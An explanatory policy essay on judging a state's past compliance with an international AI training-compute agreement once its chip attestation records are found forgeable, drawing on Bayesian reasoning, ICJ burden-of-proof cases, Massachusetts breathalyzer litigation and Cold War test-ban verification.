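# Judging past compliance with an AI agreement after its verification evidence is found unreliable

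## What is lost when past verification evidence fails

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others keep to the rules. Researchers propose to automate much of that checking. Chips and monitoring devices would continuously record what each party's computers did, and the other parties would use the record to judge compliance. If the recording system turns out to have had a flaw from the beginning, every record it ever produced becomes doubtful, and the parties must decide what to believe about years in which nothing looked wrong.

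Nobody has yet had to make that decision about AI, because no binding agreement of this sort exists. Thinking it through early is still worthwhile, because once a flaw is public, each government knows which answer favors it.

### Limits on training, and the records that would show compliance

Limits in AI agreements often target training, the computation that produces a model. Training a leading model ties up thousands of specialised chips for months, and inspectors can find and count chips far more easily than data or algorithms. Drafters therefore tend to write limits as a total number of arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes strict limits, banning any training run above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring above 10^22. *Proving the Negative*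 (Daley, 2026) describes a softer US–China bargain in which large runs stay legal if each side declares them in advance and lets a joint body monitor them, which gives each side warning of the other's large runs.

The hard part is showing that no undeclared run took place, because a state has to account for nearly everything its chips did.

This is the job of attestations. An attestation is a signed record, produced by a chip or monitoring device, stating what a computer ran or how it was configured. In the version that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, outline, the process goes roughly like this:

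1. The chip starts only with approved system software, so its owner cannot quietly install software that keeps false logs.
2. The approved software logs each job: the code, the data and the model or output that resulted.
3. The chip signs the log with a secret key that the owner can neither read nor overwrite.
4. The other party checks the signatures, and checks that no logs are missing.

The other party can then compare the chip-hours used by verified jobs with the total a data centre had available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. If verified jobs used nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

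The whole inference depends on the signatures being trustworthy. Published research has shown that attackers can forge some hardware attestation, and Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features mixed at best. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million high-end chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

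### Why proposals stack several layers

The standard answer to unreliable checks is to have more than one. A verification layer is one self-contained way of checking compliance, and Baker and colleagues set a fairly demanding test for what counts. A full layer has to cover four questions:

- Did the declared computing happen as declared?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did known data centres do anything undeclared?
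- Are there hidden data centres?

A cheating state will exploit whichever question the verifier answers worst, so a set of checks is only about as good as its weakest answer. The paper finds six candidate verification layers that are largely independent of one another.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs and signs a record of its own work | Severe security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
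| Network taps | Separate devices, vetted by both sides, intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power draw and similar signals, while trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Imprecise, with technical problems still unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially, with protection and perhaps rewards | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
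| Staff interviews | Verifiers question employees and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence, with or without cooperation | Third parties find it hard to check |

The layers also protect each other. A state that wants to defeat the chips needs people to find a weakness or tamper with the hardware, and any of them might reveal it.

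For evidence about the past, though, a backup layer helps only if it was running at the time and someone kept its output. Baker and colleagues expect that states could set up the three personnel layers with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. An early agreement might well rely on one technical layer and some interviews.

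### An invented case

Two states, A and B, sign an agreement. The figures below are illustrative and forecast nothing.

- **The rule:** no undeclared training run above 10^26 operations.
- **The chips:** 100,000 per state, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, at 40% average use.
- **The record:** 36 months of attestations from both states, all clean.
- **The flaw:** researchers then discover that, from the first day, either state could have forged its attestations.

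The chip speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that Scher and colleagues take as their unit. They consider 50% use realistic but optimistic, so 40% is a modest assumption. The limit is a hundred times looser than theirs.

Each state's chips together perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the whole fleet would reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Over 36 months it performs about 3.8 × 10^27 operations, nearly 38 times the limit. A single forbidden run would therefore take up only about 2.6% of the state's total computation, and some 2,600 chips could complete it by working on nothing else for the full three years. This is a problem for the backup layers, since Baker and colleagues think external sensors and taps suit situations where a small undeclared fraction is not a major concern.

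The discovery in this case is an invalidation because it shows that records both states had accepted as evidence could have been false. The affected period, meaning the time whose records nobody can now rely on, is all 36 months.

An invalidation falls far short of proving a breach. The flaw shows that State A could have trained a forbidden model while giving State B a clean record, but not that it did. To cheat this way, State A would have had to learn of the flaw before it became public, forge records for weeks at least, and keep everyone involved quiet. According to Baker and colleagues, the people who would typically know about a violation are the engineers who did the training, the officials who ordered it and the specialists who defeated the monitoring. A bug in a chip is not evidence that anyone did these things.

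The two states can no longer tell from the records whether the rule was kept. Before the discovery, supposedly only an honest state could produce a clean record. Now a cheating state could have produced the same files, though how much this should change anyone's estimate of cheating is a question of probabilities. Honest states are also worse off, because if State A kept the rule for three years, it has lost its best way to show that it did.

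### Burden, standard and presumption

Once the records are no longer useful, the judgment about past compliance may depend on rules about proof. A dispute over a rental deposit involves all the relevant rules.

Suppose a tenant moves out and the landlord wants to keep $400 of the deposit for a scratched floor. The landlord carries the burden of proof, which has two parts. The landlord must first produce evidence, such as a photograph of the scratch, or the claim fails at once. The landlord must also persuade the adjudicator, and loses if the adjudicator hears both sides and still cannot tell who scratched the floor. The standard of proof is how sure the adjudicator has to be. "More likely than not" is enough for a deposit dispute, while a criminal court would have to be far surer before convicting the tenant of vandalism.

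Suppose the tenant signed an inventory on moving in, and it lists the floor as undamaged. The adjudicator now presumes that the floor was undamaged that day, which means treating this as true until evidence displaces it. The tenant therefore has to produce evidence, perhaps an older photograph that already shows the scratch. If the lease made the signed inventory final, the presumption would be conclusive and no photograph would help.

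Then it turns out that the letting agency's app marked every uninspected floor "undamaged". The floor may still have been undamaged, but the inventory is no longer evidence either way. Unless someone finds other evidence, whoever has the burden of proof loses $400.

When the verification evidence fails, the burden of proof alone decides whether State A is found compliant. State A is found compliant if State B must prove a breach, and in breach if State A must prove that it complied, because neither state has evidence to produce. The two states could instead record an unverified status, a formal finding that compliance in the period can be neither confirmed nor denied, and then argue about what follows from it.

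Treaty drafters already use presumptions. Under the text that Scher and colleagues propose, a broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. This presumption goes against the owner, but the owner can rebut it by getting that certification. Under a harsher clause, unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence (roughly, AI capable of destroying humanity), and the clause includes no way for the accused party to show otherwise.

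Instruments cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert; each reflected how much remaining doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

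### Where AI verification stands in late 2026

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their official statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include no limit on AI development and no way to verify one.

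Companies have made voluntary commitments on safety, but leading developers have in some cases fallen short of them, according to Baker and colleagues. There is some interest in further measures. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* in the newsletter amodo.

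Verification tools are still immature. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before use. A year later, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if states tried immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. In the most recent assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need further research and testing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues for using export control to try out methods that broader AI agreements could later adopt.

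### Past findings in the published proposals

Proposals for AI agreements have multiplied, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find no structured method for assessing where those proposals might fail in practice. Most published work covers related problems rather than the narrower question of what happens to old findings when a verification layer fails.

Baker and colleagues, for instance, have an appendix on ambiguous findings. It sets out five responses, in rising order of severity:

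- ask for clarification;
- investigate the suspect site or activity more intensively;
- use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows;
- demand a temporary shutdown of computing clusters;
- impose partial penalties.

All five are meant for cases where there is some sign that a particular party may have done something wrong. An invalidation involves no such sign and affects every user of the system at once. The mismatch is clearest with the shutdown, which would assure State B that no violation is happening now in State A's declared clusters, when State B is worried about a violation that may have ended two years ago.

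The same appendix mentions that when results are unclear, nuclear inspectors re-establish the inventory by counting all the material again. This works for uranium because the uranium is still there. Inspectors could also recount State A's 100,000 chips, but they would learn nothing about what the chips computed in the seventh month.

Baker and colleagues list several remedies for a newly found vulnerability: patching the software, revoking the keys, stopping use of the hardware, or relying on another method. These likewise protect future records but do not make the old ones more reliable. They also observe that verifiers could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, but a hidden flaw in a state's chips is not a refusal to cooperate.

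Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. That seems right, but they would also need to agree on what happens if the evidence fails and nobody knows whether there was a breach.

Storing evidence only briefly, as one published proposal allows, could make the loss worse. Some checks require a state to store training data or users' prompts so that a verifier can re-run the work later. Because this material is often sensitive, Baker and colleagues suggest that the storage period could be short, perhaps days, especially when checks find no discrepancy. Developers have their own reasons to keep training data, but fewer to keep prompts. In the invented case, the checks found no discrepancy for 36 months, so a state that followed the suggestion would have spent three years deleting the material it now needs to rebuild its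 record.

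## Working out which past records are affected

Before the parties argue about who must prove what, they need to know how much evidence they have lost. A flaw in one component rarely ruins everything, though a party that wants to leave the agreement has a reason to say it does. The work falls into four steps:

1. Date the flaw, from the first day anyone could have used it to the day a checked repair closed it.
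2. List every site that used the flawed component and every finding that relied on its output.
3. Check whether any other verification layer depends on the same component.
4. Separate the records that the parties can correct from those they must discard.

### Dating the flaw

The affected period starts on the first day someone could have used the flaw, whether or not anyone did. For a hardware flaw, that is the day the chip went into service, and for a bug introduced by a software update, it is the day the site installed the update. If the bug in the invented case had arrived at the start of month 21, the first 20 months of records would be unaffected.

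A stolen signing key casts doubt even on records made before the theft. Someone who copies the key in month 21 can sign a false record and date it to month 5, so the older records can be trusted only if the other party had copies of them before then.

The period of doubtful records also continues after the day of discovery, until someone repairs the component and the other party checks the repair. It may end on different days at different sites.

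### The Massachusetts breath tests

Massachusetts courts spent years on this kind of dating problem in drunk driving cases. In June 2011, police there began using a new breathalyzer, the Alcotest 9510. The Office of Alcohol Testing, a four-person unit of the state police laboratory, certified each device once a year. Hundreds of defendants challenged their breath test results, and the courts combined about 600 of their cases into one, known as the Ananias litigation.

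Silvia (2023), a former lead attorney for the state, recounts what followed in *Breath Test Litigation Update*. In February 2017 the judge found that the device could give reliable results but that its certification could not be trusted, because the office had no written certification procedure until September 2014. The judge therefore presumed that results were unreliable if the office had certified the device between June 2011 and mid-September 2014. Prosecutors could overcome this presumption by showing that the office had certified that particular device properly. The judge's first order had dated the device's introduction to 2012, a year late, so the start date had to be corrected.

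The rescue hearings exposed a worse problem in August 2017, when it emerged that the office had been hiding worksheets on which devices failed certification. A court had ordered the office to produce every worksheet. It produced 1,976, of which 11 showed a failure, and deliberately withheld another 432 that showed failures. Including those raises the share of worksheets showing a failure from 0.6% to about 18%.

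The two sides then disagreed about the end date. The state proposed 31 August 2017, when the defendants had received the missing worksheets. The defendants wanted the exclusion to last until an outside body accredited the office. The judge wanted it to last until the results were reliable and the public would trust that they were, and set seven conditions, mostly about training, disclosure and publication. The judge ruled on these conditions in July 2019 in the Boston Municipal and District Court Departments' *Memorandum of Decision on Commonwealth's Motion to Admit Breath Tests Results*. The state had met the last one on 18 April 2019, when the office posted information about the accreditation requirements on its website. The exclusion window thus ran from 1 June 2011 to 18 April 2019, more than twice as long as the original one.

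The same order settled how to sort results at the edge of the window. The state wanted to use the date of the breath test, but the judge used the date of certification because certification was the step that had failed. A test in May 2019 on a device last certified in March 2019 is therefore still excluded. Attestations similarly need to be sorted by when someone last properly checked the device, which may be much earlier than the date on the record.

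The courts took longer to settle what the window meant for people already convicted. Lindsay Hallinan's breath test at a police checkpoint in October 2013 showed 0.23%, nearly three times the legal limit. Her lawyer thought the case unwinnable, and she made an admission that Massachusetts courts treat like a guilty plea. A judge later refused to let her withdraw it because she could not connect the office's misconduct to her own case. She had never asked for the worksheets, so nobody had hidden them from her.

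The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, reversed that decision in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), its main ruling on the affair. The court excluded breath results obtained during the window from all pending and future prosecutions. It also gave every defendant who had pleaded guilty based on such a result a conclusive presumption that egregious government misconduct had occurred. The court put the number affected at about 27,000 and thought it wrong to make each of them prove the same misconduct again. That number comes from notices about tests up to August 2017, so the full window may cover more people.

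Even with the presumption, a defendant who wants a conviction undone must still show a reasonable probability that he or she would not have pleaded guilty knowing of the misconduct. This depends mostly on the other evidence and on what the plea bargain was worth. Hallinan succeeded because the rest of the case against her was weak, consisting of a brief encounter with two troopers and a remark about having had three drinks. Her lawyer also swore that he would have advised a trial without the breath result.

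Some groups that filed briefs wanted the court to dismiss every case in the window, as it had dismissed many convictions after an earlier scandal at the state's drug laboratories. The court declined. Prosecutors usually have no drug case without a laboratory certificate, but they can prove drunk driving through roadside tests, police observations, blood tests or the driver's own statements.

An AI agreement could borrow the general approach of excluding the doubtful records in bulk and then checking what else supported each finding. The presumption of misconduct transfers less well, because it was a response to deliberate concealment by government staff, and a chip flaw that nobody knew about involves no misconduct. Excluding attestations would also hurt the accused state, because they are its own evidence, whereas in Massachusetts the bad records belonged to the accuser, so excluding them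 helped the accused.

The start date may not be final either. As Silvia notes, *Hallinan* does not address the breathalyzer police used before 2011, and the office's dysfunction seems unlikely to have begun only when the new machines arrived.

### Sites, findings and shared parts

Once the parties have settled the dates, they can list which chips had the flaw and where they were. Records from unaffected chips are still valid, but they may not be enough to rule out a forbidden run. In the invented case, about 2,600 chips working for three years were enough for such a run, so a flaw in 5% of a state's 100,000 chips would affect 5,000 chips, more than enough for one.

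The parties also have to list findings, because one component may support several. A flaw that allows false job logs undermines any finding about what the chips computed, but not an inspector's count of the chips in the building. Some findings rest on earlier ones. If State B approved a large training run in the third year because the first two years looked compliant, the parties have to list that approval too.

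Shared parts are harder to spot. The six candidate layers that Baker and colleagues describe are largely independent by design, but the equipment that states install may be less independent. A network tap might sign its output with the same model of security chip, and the trusted computers that re-run samples of declared work might contain the flawed processor. Evidence gathered by people can also depend on the records. Interviewers may have used the job logs to decide whom to question, and an intelligence agency may have moved its analysts away from sites that looked clean. The failure of the logs doesn't make this evidence false, but the parties have less of it than they thought.

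### When old measurements can be recalculated

Sometimes the old records are sound but people misinterpret them. For much of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking a nuclear testing limit, largely because of this kind of mistake.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield, or explosive energy, of the Hiroshima bomb. American analysts measured the seismic waves from each Soviet test at stations outside the country and then converted the magnitude into a yield. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the conversion:

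M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. Many of those explosions were American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. The bias correction is supposed to remove this difference. Americans had known since the mid-1960s that they needed one, because the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

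In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel agreed to a correction but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives B, the slope of magnitude against log yield, as about 0.79 and the difference between the sites as about 0.35 magnitude units. With those figures, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would look like one of about 420 kilotons with no correction and about 250 kilotons with half the correction.

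From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly charged the Soviet Union with "likely" violations. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that US agencies split three to three over the charge in 1987, with the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA doubting it, and that President Reagan broke the tie in favour of making it. The dispute was over the size of the bias correction, and the value then in use was "much too low".

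Scientists still had the old seismic readings, so they could re-estimate the size of past tests with a better formula. The Office of Technology Assessment (1988), a research agency of the US Congress, published new estimates for the six largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The estimates averaged 152.7 kilotons using one type of seismic wave and 149.7 using a second type, where it was available. Some estimates slightly above the 150-kiloton limit were to be expected, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should come out a little high. The agency also noted that the same method put about as many American tests over the limit.

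Sykes recomputed the magnitudes of all known tests in the main Kazakh testing area. Five tests conducted after the treaty took effect had estimated yields above its 150-kiloton limit, the highest at 170, but all were consistent with compliance. A test from July 1973, before the limit applied, was estimated at 193 kilotons, high enough for the method to place it confidently above 150. The method could not rule out yields that exceeded the limit by 10% or less. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) similarly concluded that no major violation had occurred, but that the pattern fitted either full compliance or a few slight breaches.

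Recalculation lowered some estimates, but it raised the one for the test of 27 October 1984 from 140 kilotons in the 1988 figures to 170 in Sykes's 1991 figures.

A revised formula also invites suspicion, because somebody has to choose the revision. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* objected that the 1977 correction had reclassified tests of around 300 kilotons as compliant and spared the Carter administration a confrontation. Independent measurement was the best answer to that objection. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its tests on site, and the New York Times reported American and Soviet results of 115 and 122 kilotons for the Soviet explosion. Soviet scientists then published the yields of many older tests, which closely matched a formula that Sykes had fitted without using them. The joint tests led to ratification in December 1990, according to the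 Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). By then the Bush administration had dropped the word "likely" and wrote only of what "past evidence suggested".

The correction was possible because the raw readings had survived out of the accused party's reach, and because scientists could still measure the error years later. Some AI records would meet both conditions. Suppose a power meter at a data centre turns out to have read 8% low since it was installed three years ago. If the meter is still there and its seals are intact, inspectors can compare it with an accurate one and scale up the past readings.

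If a state could have forged attestations and written whatever it liked in the log, no formula can recover what the chips did, and the parties have to discard the record. They should check each part of the record separately, though, because a flaw might let a state mislabel its jobs without letting it change a chip's running total of operating hours. In that case, the totals are still usable.

### How far the estimate moves

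Once the parties know which records are gone, they can work out how much the loss should change their view of past compliance. The percentages here are invented, but the method is standard.

Suppose that before looking at any evidence, State B puts the chance that State A broke the rule at 10%. The attestations would look clean 5% of the time if State A broke the rule and 99% of the time if it complied, with false alarms making up the other 1%.

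In 1,000 such cases, the state would cheat in 100, and five of those would produce a clean record. It would comply in the other 900, and 891 of those would produce a clean record. Five of the 896 clean records, or about 0.6%, would therefore come from cheating. Before anyone found the flaw, State B could be about 99.4% confident that a clean record came from a state that complied.

Once the verification evidence is found unreliable, a state that cheated is about as likely to have a clean record as one that complied, so the estimated probability that the state cheated goes back to 10%.

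The estimated chance of a violation should not rise above the starting 10% merely because the records failed. US officials came close to that mistake in the testing dispute. Van der Vink and Paine recount that in 1988 the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that the government could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling a violation likely. Being unable to check is a reason to return to the starting estimate and look for other evidence.

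Other evidence may well exist. Suppose another layer of verification, such as staff interviews, does not share the flaw and gave a clean result. This check is weaker and would give a clean result in 40% of breaches and 95% of compliant cases. Of the 1,000 cases, 40 breaches and 855 compliant cases would give clean results, so the chance of a breach falls from 10% to about 4.5%.

| What State B has | Starting chance of a breach | Clean result if State A cheated | Clean result if State A complied | Chance of a breach afterwards |
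|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestations, before the flaw is known | 10% | 5% | 99% | 0.6% |
| Attestations, once they tell it nothing | 10% | 99% | 99% | 10% |
| A surviving layer | 10% | 40% | 95% | 4.5% |
| A surviving layer, if State A probably knew of the flaw | 30% | 40% | 95% | 15% |

The last row starts from 30% because a state that knows how to cheat safely has more reason to try. A state can plan to exploit a flaw that works every time and that only it knows about, but not ordinary measurement error. Under the test ban, for example, US seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Van der Vink and Paine estimated that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of passing for a legal one, and the same chance of looking like 600 kilotons. An old internal bug report, or a quiet repair to the state's own military systems, would be good reason to start from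 the higher figure.

Returning to 10% is also a worst case for State A, because it assumes that every cheat would have found the flaw. If only half of them would have, about 52 of the 100 cheating cases produce clean records instead of five, and the chance of a breach is about 5.6%. An obscure flaw that took specialists years to find should therefore cast less suspicion on an honest state than one that any competent engineer could have noticed.

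These figures are only as good as their inputs, and the two states will disagree most about the starting chance. They can at least use the arithmetic to see where they disagree. The standard of proof determines whether 4.5% or 15% is low enough to accept.

### Why 36 clean months are not 36 checks

State A will probably point out that its record was clean for 36 months running. That would be far better evidence than a single clean month if each month were a separate check. If each check had a 5% chance of missing an ongoing violation, the chance of missing it two months in a row would be 0.25%, and three months in a row 1 in 8,000. After 36 clean months, there would be practically no doubt left.

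But a state that could forge the first month's record could forge all the others in the same way. A cheating state is roughly as likely to produce 36 clean records as to produce one, because the later records add no further obstacle.

State B could have allowed for this from the start by assuming, say, a 1% chance that a cheating state knew an undiscovered way to forge everything. If it had initially put the chance of a breach at 10%, no number of clean records could then have lowered that estimate below about 0.1%.

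Seismologists draw the same distinction between random errors, which vary from one reading to the next, and systematic errors, which push every reading the same way. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example in which each method of estimating a yield could be wrong by a factor of two. Combining two independent methods cuts that to 1.6, and combining three cuts it to 1.5, but only the random part of the error shrinks. Averaging more stations would not have corrected the Alaskan estimate, because analysts applied the same Nevada formula to every station's reading. Estimates from the other wave types partly shared this problem, since analysts had also fitted those formulas to Nevada tests and did not yet know how to adjust them for Kazakhstan.

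Another reason to discount the 36 months is that the forbidden run would take the whole fleet about 29 days, so it might have fallen almost entirely within one of them. Honest records from the other 35 months would then provide no evidence about whether it happened.

A further check adds real evidence if a cheating state would have had to defeat a different safeguard to pass it. If State A had replaced a third of its chips with an unaffected model in month 13, the later records from those chips would count separately. So would a surprise inspection in month 30 using State B's own equipment. When the parties review the affected period, they should therefore count the different safeguards a cheating state would have had to defeat. In the invented case, all the attestations together count as one.

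## Presuming compliance unless a breach is proved

Once the attestations no longer count as evidence, the parties could continue to treat State A as compliant for the 36 months unless State B proves that State A broke the rule.

Disputes between states already work roughly this way. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice restated the long-standing principle that whoever asserts a fact must establish it. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), Costa Rica complained to the same court that Nicaragua had banned night-time boat traffic on the San Juan River. Costa Rica argued that lights would make the river safe without a ban, but it lost the point because it offered nothing on whether lights were practical, what they would cost or whether they would work. State B would be in a similar position if its only argument was that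 State A could have forged its records.

International law also presumes good faith. Cheng (1987), in *General Principles of Law as Applied by International Courts and Tribunals*, quotes the principle that treaty parties are "always assumed to be acting honestly and in good faith". Under this principle, State B could not fill the gap in the evidence with a theory about State A's motives. To claim that State A chose the flawed chips on purpose, for example, State B would need something like an old internal bug report.

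However, the court places the burden of proof on whichever state makes the claim. If State B suspends the agreement because it alleges that State A broke it, State B must prove the breach. If State A asks for a benefit that depends on past compliance, such as approval for a larger training run, State A must prove that it complied. The same missing evidence could therefore hurt either state, depending on which one has to prove its claim. A treaty that adopts this option should state explicitly that the burden stays with the accuser.

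### Precaution does not move the burden

In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. It argued that the river treaty reversed the burden of proof because it took a precautionary approach, meaning roughly that states should act against serious harm before the proof is complete. Alternatively, it argued that the treaty placed the burden equally on both states. The court rejected both arguments because it found no support for either in the treaty.

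State B might well make Argentina's argument and say a forbidden model could be so dangerous that State A should have to prove it never trained one. Under this precedent, the danger alone would not reverse the burden of proof, and the drafters would have to write the reversal into the treaty.

The International Court of Justice softened the rule by expecting the accused state to cooperate in providing evidence it holds. Argentina won part of its case. The court found no breach of Uruguay's substantive duties to protect the environment, but found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties to cooperate. According to the court's summary of the case, Uruguay had authorised the mills without first informing the two countries' joint river commission.

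Procedural breaches are much easier to prove, because the accuser usually knows whether it received a notice. State B may never be able to show that State A trained a forbidden model, but it can easily show that it asked for a record and didn't get it.

### When only the state has the documents

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010) is more favorable to an accuser. Diallo, a Guinean who owned companies in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was detained there before his expulsion in January 1996. Guinea said the first detention lasted 66 days without a break. Congo said it released him after two days and rearrested him in January.

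The file contained a committal note dated 5 November 1995 and a release document dated 10 January 1996. Congo claimed that Diallo had been released and rearrested in between, but it could not produce any document showing this. It pointed to a letter he had written to the government on 30 November that did not mention being in prison. The letter did not persuade the court, because Diallo had been able to write letters from detention, and the court found that he had been detained for the full 66 days.

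The judges reasoned that the burden of proof depends on the type of fact. Someone who claims that an authority skipped a required procedure has to prove a negative, which is hard, while an authority that followed the procedure can usually produce the paperwork. The court said that neither party alone bears the burden on such facts. It also cautioned that a missing document does not always mean a breach, because some duties don't normally generate documents, and that the court must allow for the time that has passed.

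Guinea still had to support its own claims. It alleged a second detention of 17 days, but it had no evidence for this and had given two different starting dates. The court accepted only the last part of that period, from 25 January, because Congo admitted it. The court also rejected an allegation of death threats because there was no evidence for it.

*Diallo* helps State B only in part. State A holds the job logs, training data and staff records, much as Congo held the prison paperwork. But the claimant in *Diallo* alleged that something had not been done, whereas State B alleges a forbidden run, and State A would have to prove that none took place. The case is therefore most useful to State B on duties that normally leave a record, such as declaring large jobs, obtaining approvals or storing training data, and less useful on the ban itself. If the treaty let State A delete its data after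 a few days, the missing data would prove very little.

### When one state controls the territory

The court's oldest case on this problem arose from an incident on 22 October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and 45 sailors died. Britain had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it in 1945, so someone had laid the mines since then. Britain could not get direct evidence of who had done it, because Albania controlled the coast.

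Britain's main theory was that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Britain's witness described seeing mines loaded onto the ships in a Yugoslav port a few days before the explosions. The International Court of Justice (1949) held that this evidence was not enough to support so grave a charge, and that the identity of the minelayers remained unknown.

Britain's fallback argument was that Albania must at least have known. The judges refused to shift the burden of proof, because a state does not necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory. But other states may ask it for an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because the victim of a breach often cannot get direct proof from inside another state's borders, the court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences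 still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

Two sets of facts met that test. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British ships there, and after the minefield was discovered it protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines. Laying the mines would also have taken two to two and a half hours, within about 500 metres of the coast and in view of Albanian lookout posts. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

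Quincy Wright argued in *Corfu Channel Case* (1949), an editorial comment on the judgment, that this approach shifted the burden of proof in practice. That is partly true, since Albania lost partly because it had no good explanation for its behaviour. But Britain first had to build a detailed case, and under the same evidence rules it could not prove the connivance.

*Corfu Channel* is difficult for State B to rely on because Britain started with two damaged ships. Everyone agreed that something unlawful had happened, and the dispute was about who knew. State B has no comparable evidence of a breach, and the case becomes useful only once it finds some, such as a powerful undeclared model. If a company in State A had trained that model, State B could argue that a government that closely supervised its data centres must have noticed 2,600 chips doing unexplained work for three years.

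State B also could not lawfully collect the proof without State A's consent. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes and cut 22 mines, saying it needed to secure them before someone removed the evidence. According to the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, a summary of the judgment, the court found unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, although it relied on the minefield in ruling against Albania. An AI agreement would need to give State B a lawful way to obtain the records.

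### What State B could prove

| What State B alleges | Who holds the best evidence | What State B could realistically prove without State A's records |
|---|---|---|
| State A did an undeclared run above the limit | State A, in its job logs, training data and staff | Very little, unless a whistleblower, a leaked model or good intelligence turns up |
| State A knew of the flaw before it became public | State A, in its bug reports and repair orders | Sometimes enough, for instance if it had quietly repaired its own military systems |
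| A company did the run and State A's government knew | The company and the government | The government's knowledge, by inference, but only after proving the run |
| State A failed to hand over records it had to keep | Both states | Usually enough, from its own request and the reply |

State B cares most about the first row. The chips could do the forbidden run inside a declared building that would be busy anyway, so the run would look like lawful work in satellite images or on an electricity bill.

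### The case for and against

The best argument for presuming compliance is that neither state caused the flaw and both lost their evidence on the same day. The argument is weaker if State A designed the chips or wrote the faulty software, because State A then had a better chance of finding the flaw first.

False accusations also do harm. If the chance of a breach is 10%, as State B assumed before seeing any evidence, nine out of ten accusations based on the flaw alone would be wrong. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, recalls that overzealous Cold War enforcers mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. The publicity sometimes pushed governments to judge compliance before anyone had properly analysed the data. If the parties cannot resolve a dispute, one of them may leave the treaty.

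Another advantage is that governments already accept this rule in court, so negotiators would not have to invent one or explain why their own country should agree to a harsher one.

However, the presumption rewards a state that exploited the flaw. Suppose State A discovered it in month 3 and started a forbidden run. State A could pass verification with forged attestations while the flaw stayed secret, and would be presumed compliant once the flaw became public. Only its own staff or foreign intelligence could expose the breach. State A would also have a reason to keep as few records as the treaty allowed, because they could only help State B prove a breach.

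Honest states also gain little from this presumption. A state that kept the rule receives the same finding as one that broke it and hid the evidence, so the finding does little to restore trust. Ifft writes that international organisations may know enough to say that a state broke its obligations, but should be careful about certifying compliance, because inspectors may have missed the right site, day or witness. A finding under this option should therefore read "no breach established" rather than "complied", because nobody knows whether the state complied.

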